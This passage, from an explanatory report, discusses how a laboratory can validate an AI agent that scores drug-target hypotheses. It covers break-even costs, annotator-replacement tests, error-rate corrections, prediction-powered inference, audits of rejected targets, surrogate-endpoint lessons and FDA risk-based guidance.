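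The biologist may fail to reject some false targets, especially if she knows that the agent has approved them. Suppose she reviews the 114 passed targets without knowing the agent's verdict, rejects 70 percent of the false ones and keeps 80 percent of the true ones. About 29 false and 13 true targets remain, so the positive predictive value rises from 14 to 30 percent. If she knows that the agent has approved every target, she might reject only 30 percent of the false ones and keep 95 percent of the true ones. The value would then rise only to 18 percent, and the review would still take 38 hours.

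The group could make this less likely by mixing 50 randomly chosen rejected targets into the list and hiding the agent's verdicts and scores. The review would then take about 55 hours, and the biologist could no longer assume that the agent had approved whatever she was reading. The extra targets would also provide a rough check on the agent's rejections. Even if she could recognize every true target and found none among the 50, up to about 6 percent of the 886 rejected targets, or roughly 50, could still be true.

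## What evidence would justify relying on an automated score?

The evidence a laboratory needs depends on how it will use the score. A bad score that makes a biologist read the wrong page first wastes twenty minutes of her time. But if her group reports a target as a finding because an agent scored it highly, other laboratories may spend years building on it.

### The break-even rule

Testing a hypothesis pays on average if:

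positive predictive value × worth of a true hit > cost of a test

In the earlier example, 14 percent of the fibrosis targets that the agent passed would work. The group would need about seven tests per success (1/0.14), so testing these targets is worthwhile only if a working target is worth more than seven tests. If the group picked targets at random from the full list, of which 2 percent would work, a working target would have to be worth more than 50 tests.

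A step breaks even when the share of true targets equals the cost of the step divided by the value of a true target. The next table uses invented costs and assumes that a true target is worth $500,000 to the group after subtracting the costs of all later steps.

| Decision | Cost per target | Break-even share of true targets |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | $30 | 0.006% |
| Check against existing patient data | $500 | 0.1% |
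| Run an experiment in liver cells | $20,000 | 4% |
| Fund a study in mice | $150,000 | 30% |

Reading costs so little that it would pay for itself even if the pages were chosen at random, provided the reader can recognize a good target. The agent makes the most difference to the cell experiments, which lose money on random targets (2 percent) but make money on targets the agent passes (14 percent). A pass is not enough to justify a mouse study.

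The group usually has to guess how much a hit is worth. The rule ignores what the group learns from a failed test, and it does not say which targets to choose when more of them meet the threshold than the group can test. The agent also has to choose better than the biologist, unless she has too little time to choose the targets herself. If 20 percent of her choices would work, the group should not use an agent whose choices work 14 percent of the time.

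The table has no row for reporting a finding because the rule does not apply to it. The group needs the experimental result before it can tell readers that a target works, however valuable that target would be.

### Can the agent take a rater's place?

When a group only wants help with reading, it may be enough for the agent to do what another biologist would do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to check this. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items. With three biologists, it works like this:

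1. Set one biologist aside. For each target, see whether her score or the LLM judge's is closer to the scores of the other two. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of targets on which the judge did at least as well as she did, and the share on which she did at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than hers minus an allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human ratings.
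4. Repeat this for the other two biologists, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the biologist does at least as well on 80 percent of the targets and the judge on 65 percent. The judge is 15 points behind, which is within the 20-point allowance for experts, so with enough targets it would still win. A judge can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, even if it is not as good as the expert.

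Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Results also varied within a task: models rating images of skin lesions passed on color-related features but struggled with shape-related ones. A laboratory should therefore run the test separately for novelty, feasibility and any other criterion it plans to use.

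This test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is awkward if the group's immunologist can judge only the immune targets. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, swaps one for the model's, and compares the agreement within the human panel to the agreement within the mixed panel. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the biologists' agreement is 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement is also 0.50. The swap may raise that to 0.55, so the mixed panel's agreement must be reliably above 0.45.

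About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with known answers, it accepted 88 percent of the models that were better than the human raters when given 100 items, and 98 percent when given 200. It accepted fewer than 5 percent of the worse models. On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt. The task mattered most, with all the models passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a set about persuasion. No dataset contained scientific hypotheses, so the fibrosis group cannot use these rates to predict its own results.

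The test also takes a lot of expert time. If three biologists each review 100 targets at twenty minutes per target, they spend 100 hours in total, which is as long as one biologist would need to read all 300 of the group's original targets. The test is worthwhile only if the agent will then score many more targets of the same kind.

A pass justifies using the judge in place of one more rater from the same pool. It does not show that the judge's ratings are right, because both tests use people's ratings as the standard. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human raters.

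The quality of the human panel also matters. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random starts to pass the test once the raters' agreement falls below 0.1, and they recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. The two lung cancer experts whose ratings showed no measurable agreement would not qualify. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a model look good, so a report of the test should describe the raters' expertise and how well they agreed.

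A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Similarly, a judge might pass against a panel of mostly liver specialists and still rank immune targets in a way immunologists would reject.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

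A laboratory that knows its agent's error rates can estimate how many of a generator's hypotheses are true, even though it does not know which ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The agent passes some true hypotheses and some false ones, so:

share passed = sensitivity × share true + false positive rate × (1 − share true)

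Solving for the share that is true gives:

share true = (share passed − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The fibrosis agent passed 11.4 percent of its list. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the share of true targets on the list is (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 2 percent, which matches the 20 true targets in 1,000.

The answer is exact here because the example supplies exact error rates. A real laboratory has to estimate them from a calibration set, meaning a set of hypotheses whose truth it already knows, and a small mistake can ruin the result. Suppose the agent passes 11.4 percent and its sensitivity is 80 percent, but the false positive rate is slightly higher or lower than the group believes:

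| True false positive rate | Share of the list that is true | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.4% | 24% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 11% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 12% | Below zero | No answer |

If the false positive rate were 9 percent instead of 10 percent, the positive predictive value would rise from 14 percent to 24 percent. At 11 percent, it would fall to 4 percent, and the cell experiments would just break even. To measure a false positive rate of 10 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, the group would need about 3,500 hypotheses that it knows to be false.

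A one-point error in sensitivity would hardly matter, because so few of the targets are true. The group should therefore focus most of its calibration effort on false hypotheses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes a method for choosing the mix of calibration cases to shorten the confidence interval.

The correction is also less reliable when the judge is weak. The formula divides by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this gap is small. If an agent passes 60 percent of true hypotheses and 50 percent of false ones, the gap is 0.10, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured pass rate by ten.

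The correction also assumes that the error rates measured on the calibration set hold for the new list. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how hard this is to guarantee. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same point. They measured its errors on a calibration set of 164 pairs, then used those error rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The model wrongly matched three of the 94 calibration pairs that made different points, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 9 percent. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty by recalculating their final figures 10,000 times with resampled data. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so they had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those pairs. They acknowledge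 that they did not test this assumption.

An agent's error rates can also differ within one list of hypotheses. It might be strict about well-studied proteins and lenient about obscure ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimation method that can use different error rates for different kinds of output, but each kind then needs its own calibration cases.

A group that mainly cares about positive predictive value can avoid most of this by testing a random sample of the targets that passed. If seven of 50 work, the estimated value is 14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 26 percent. That range is wide but lies above the 4 percent at which cell experiments break even, and it does not depend on an estimate of the false positive rate.

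### Combining many scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also corrects an automated score but does not require separate estimates of the error rates. It combines the agent's scores for a whole list of hypotheses with experts' labels for a random sample from that list. The labels can be ratings or experimental results.

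Suppose the group wants to know what share of 10,000 targets its biologist would call promising. An LLM judge scores all of them and calls 30 percent promising. The biologist reads 200, chosen at random, and calls 16 percent promising, while the judge called 28 percent of the same 200 promising. The judge was 12 points too generous on the sample, so the group subtracts 12 from 30 and gets 18 percent. In general:

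estimate = judge's average on the full list + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

This stays right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the sample is random. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise, however. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight, λ, for how far to use the judge:

estimate = expert's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the full list − judge's average on the sample)

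With λ = 1, this gives 16 + (30 − 28), or the same 18 percent. With λ = 0.5 it gives 17 percent, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge and gives the biologist's 16 percent. The method sets λ to the value that should make the estimate most precise.

The more closely the judge's scores follow the labels, the fewer labels the group needs. If the judge has scored a very long list and its scores have correlation ρ with the labels, the group can reach the same precision with a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels it would need without the judge.

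| Correlation with the labels | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| 0.35, the best in the large survey of scientists | 12% |
| 0.59, GPT-6 Astra on ideas for AI research | 35% |
| 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 81% |

Automated scores can't reduce the number of experiments needed as easily as the number of expert opinions. For the fibrosis agent, the correlation between a target passing and being true is only about 0.31, mainly because most of the targets it passes are false. With the agent's scores, the group would need roughly 10% fewer tests to estimate the share of true targets.

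Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Many laboratories would be in this position, because they would use the strongest model they can get as both generator and judge.

Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate of an average but does not make individual scores more reliable. The group can use it to compare two generators or decide whether a list is worth pursuing, but not to choose five targets from that list.

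### Auditing what the agent rejects

A laboratory that tests only the hypotheses its agent passes can learn the agent's positive predictive value, but not how many true hypotheses the agent rejected. The rejected list may seem to contain no true hypotheses only because nobody has examined it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a different setting, where an LLM judge looked for errors by AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. In one batch it reported no errors, and the paper shows that such a result puts no limit on the true error rate unless people independently label some cases.

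The remedy is to also check a random sample of the rejected hypotheses. If a share r of the rejections are mistakes, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)^n. For a sample of 100, this chance is 5 percent when r is about 3 percent, so finding no mistakes in 100 gives an upper limit on r of about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit when no mistakes are found is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

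| Rejected hypotheses checked | Upper limit if none were mistakes |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One mistake in 100 raises the upper limit to about 4.7 percent, and two raise it to about 6.2 percent.

Even if at most 3 percent of the rejected targets would work, the agent may have rejected most of the targets that would. The fibrosis agent rejected 886 targets, four of which would work. A random sample of 100 of these would miss all four about 62 percent of the time, and the group could then conclude only that the agent had rejected no more than about 25 targets that would work. Since the agent passed 16 that would work, the group could not rule out a sensitivity as low as 39 percent (16 of 41), although the actual figure is 80 percent (16 of 20).

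When true hypotheses are rare, it is more efficient to add some deliberately. The group could ask other laboratories for 30 targets that have recently worked in experiments but do not appear in any publication, have the generator write a page about each, and mix these pages into the list. If the agent passes 24 of the 30, its sensitivity on them is 80 percent. Somebody already thought these targets were worth testing, so they may be easier to recognize than the unusual ideas an agent is most likely to reject, and the random sample is still the only direct check on those ideas.

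Either kind of audit needs a reliable answer for each target. Only an experiment can show whether the agent was wrong to reject a target, since a biologist's opinion tells us only whether she would have rejected it too.

### What medicine asks of a substitute measure

Clinical trials have for decades used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that replace the outcome patients care about, such as tumor shrinkage in place of survival. Surrogates give faster and cheaper answers, which is also the appeal of an automated score.

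In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for surrogate measurements. A surrogate must predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so that once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received adds no information about the outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the second condition is needed. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The drugs did so, but 63 of the 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The heartbeats predicted death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways the measurement did not capture. In a 1996 critique of surrogate endpoints, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used cases like this one to argue that a correlation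 with the outcome does not make a measurement a valid substitute.

For an automated score, changing the generator is like changing the treatment. By Prentice's standard, a target that scores 8 should have the same chance of working whether a person, an old model or a new model proposed it. Experts' scores failed this standard in the study by Si and colleagues. The AI-written ideas lost their lead once researchers had carried them out, so the same initial score predicted a worse result for an AI-written idea than for a human one. Training a generator on an agent's scores is the riskiest case, because it may improve only the score, as the drugs improved only the heartbeats.

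Later statisticians criticized Prentice's standard as too demanding to verify, because no trial is large enough to show that a treatment has exactly zero effect beyond the surrogate. In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed comparing many trials instead, to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A laboratory could do the same with ten versions of a generator by calculating each version's average score, testing a random sample of its hypotheses, and checking whether the versions with higher scores also have more successes. This would be expensive, but a developer who claims that a new version is better because its scores are higher is assuming that this relationship holds.

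### Credibility for a stated use

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a way to match the evidence for an AI model to the decision it supports. The guidance sets out seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

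The context of use states what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the decision. Risk then depends on the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts relative to the other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA gives two invented examples:

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
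| The model checks how full each vial is, and staff also measure a sample from every batch | Low | High | Medium |

Performance criteria should be stricter when the risk is higher. If the fibrosis group let an agent choose the targets for cell experiments by itself, the agent would have high influence, but a wrong choice would cost money and harm no patient. The group would need much stronger evidence to rely on the same agent if its score helped decide which drug to give to people.

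The group would not have to follow the guidance, which is nonbinding and does not cover drug discovery. It was still a draft at the end of June 2026, according to the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left, making the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. They also take a risk-based approach, and they cover a product's whole life cycle, according to *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

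In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to AI agents used in clinical trials. Most of these researchers work for companies that develop drugs, run trials or sell AI hardware. They argue that developers should assess an agent's risk before accounting for any human review, and that the review also needs validation, which seems right given the evidence on automation bias. They also recommend checking an agent's steps as well as its answer, because a plausible answer can hide a failed search or missing data. They applied the framework to four kinds of task but have not yet shown that different assessors using it would reach the same conclusions.

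### A validation study that a laboratory could run

Suppose the fibrosis group wants to know whether its agent should choose targets for cell experiments. A study could proceed as follows:

1. **State the use and the passing mark.** The group writes down that the agent will select targets for one type of cell experiment, and that it will rely on the agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for positive predictive value is above the break-even 4 percent.
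2. **Collect recent hypotheses.** A generator proposes 1,000 targets. The group removes any whose result is already public, because the agent could have learned it in training or could look it up.
3. **Freeze the agent.** The group fixes the model version, the prompt, the tools and the score needed to pass. If it chose the threshold after seeing the results, it would probably pick one that did well by luck.
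4. **Draw two random samples.** One contains 80 of the targets that passed. The other contains 80 from the full list, which shows how well the group would do without the agent.
5. **Get blinded expert scores.** Three biologists score the sampled targets independently, without seeing the agent's scores or each other's.
6. **Test every sampled target.** The laboratory staff use the same experiment throughout, with a success criterion set in advance, and do not know which sample a target came from.
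7. **Publish the results, including the failures.** The report includes the agent's logs.

Publishing the logs would itself improve on common practice. Ding and colleagues found that 83 percent of the 24 working research systems in their survey had released code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

If the agent's positive predictive value is 14 percent, about 11 of the 80 passed targets would work, and the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 8 to 23 percent. The whole interval is above 4 percent, so the group could justify using the agent to choose cell experiments. But it is below the 30 percent needed for a mouse study, so a pass alone would not justify going straight to mice. The sample from the full list would contain one or two working targets. With samples of this size, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of showing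 that the agent does better than random choice.

The biologists' scores would show whether expert review adds anything after the agent has made its selection. If the 11 successes have much higher expert scores than the 69 failures, the group should keep the biologists in the process. With 11 successes, though, the study could detect only a large difference between how well the experts and the agent pick them out.

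Showing that the agent can replace a biologist as the first filter would take more work. The biologist would have to read all 1,000 pages, which takes 333 hours, without seeing the agent's scores, and then choose as many targets as the agent did. The laboratory could then focus on the targets that only one of them chose, because a target that both chose counts equally for both.

The main obstacle is the number of experiments. At $20,000 each, 160 tests would cost $3.2 million, and a group that can run five a year would need 32 years. A small laboratory therefore cannot validate its agent this way, but several could pool their results if they use the same agent and similar experiments. A cheaper option is a genetic screen that turns thousands of genes up or down in one experiment, like the one that supplied the correct answers for POPPER's tests. A screen covers the targets the agent rejected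 as well as those it passed, so it measures sensitivity and the false positive rate directly. However, it measures only what happens to cells in a dish, which is itself a surrogate for what would happen in a patient.

The group would have to repeat at least part of the study whenever something important changes, such as the model, prompt, generator, disease or type of experiment. Even a different measurement in the same field can make a repeat necessary, since agents that ranked battery electrolytes almost perfectly by one property did no better than chance, or worse, on another.

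If only the agent changes, the group can have the new version score the old targets and compare those scores with the existing experimental results. This works only if the new model was not trained on those results and cannot find them by searching, so the group might keep some unpublished for a while, which would delay other scientists' access to them. If the generator changes, the group needs new targets and new experiments. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a laboratory can reuse a judge's measured error rates for another model's output only if those rates stay the same, and Iyengar found that checks accepted more wrong answers when a more capable model had written them. Testing a small sample of new targets, about half passed by the agent and half rejected, would at least reveal a large change in its error rates before the group spends a year's budget on its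 choices.
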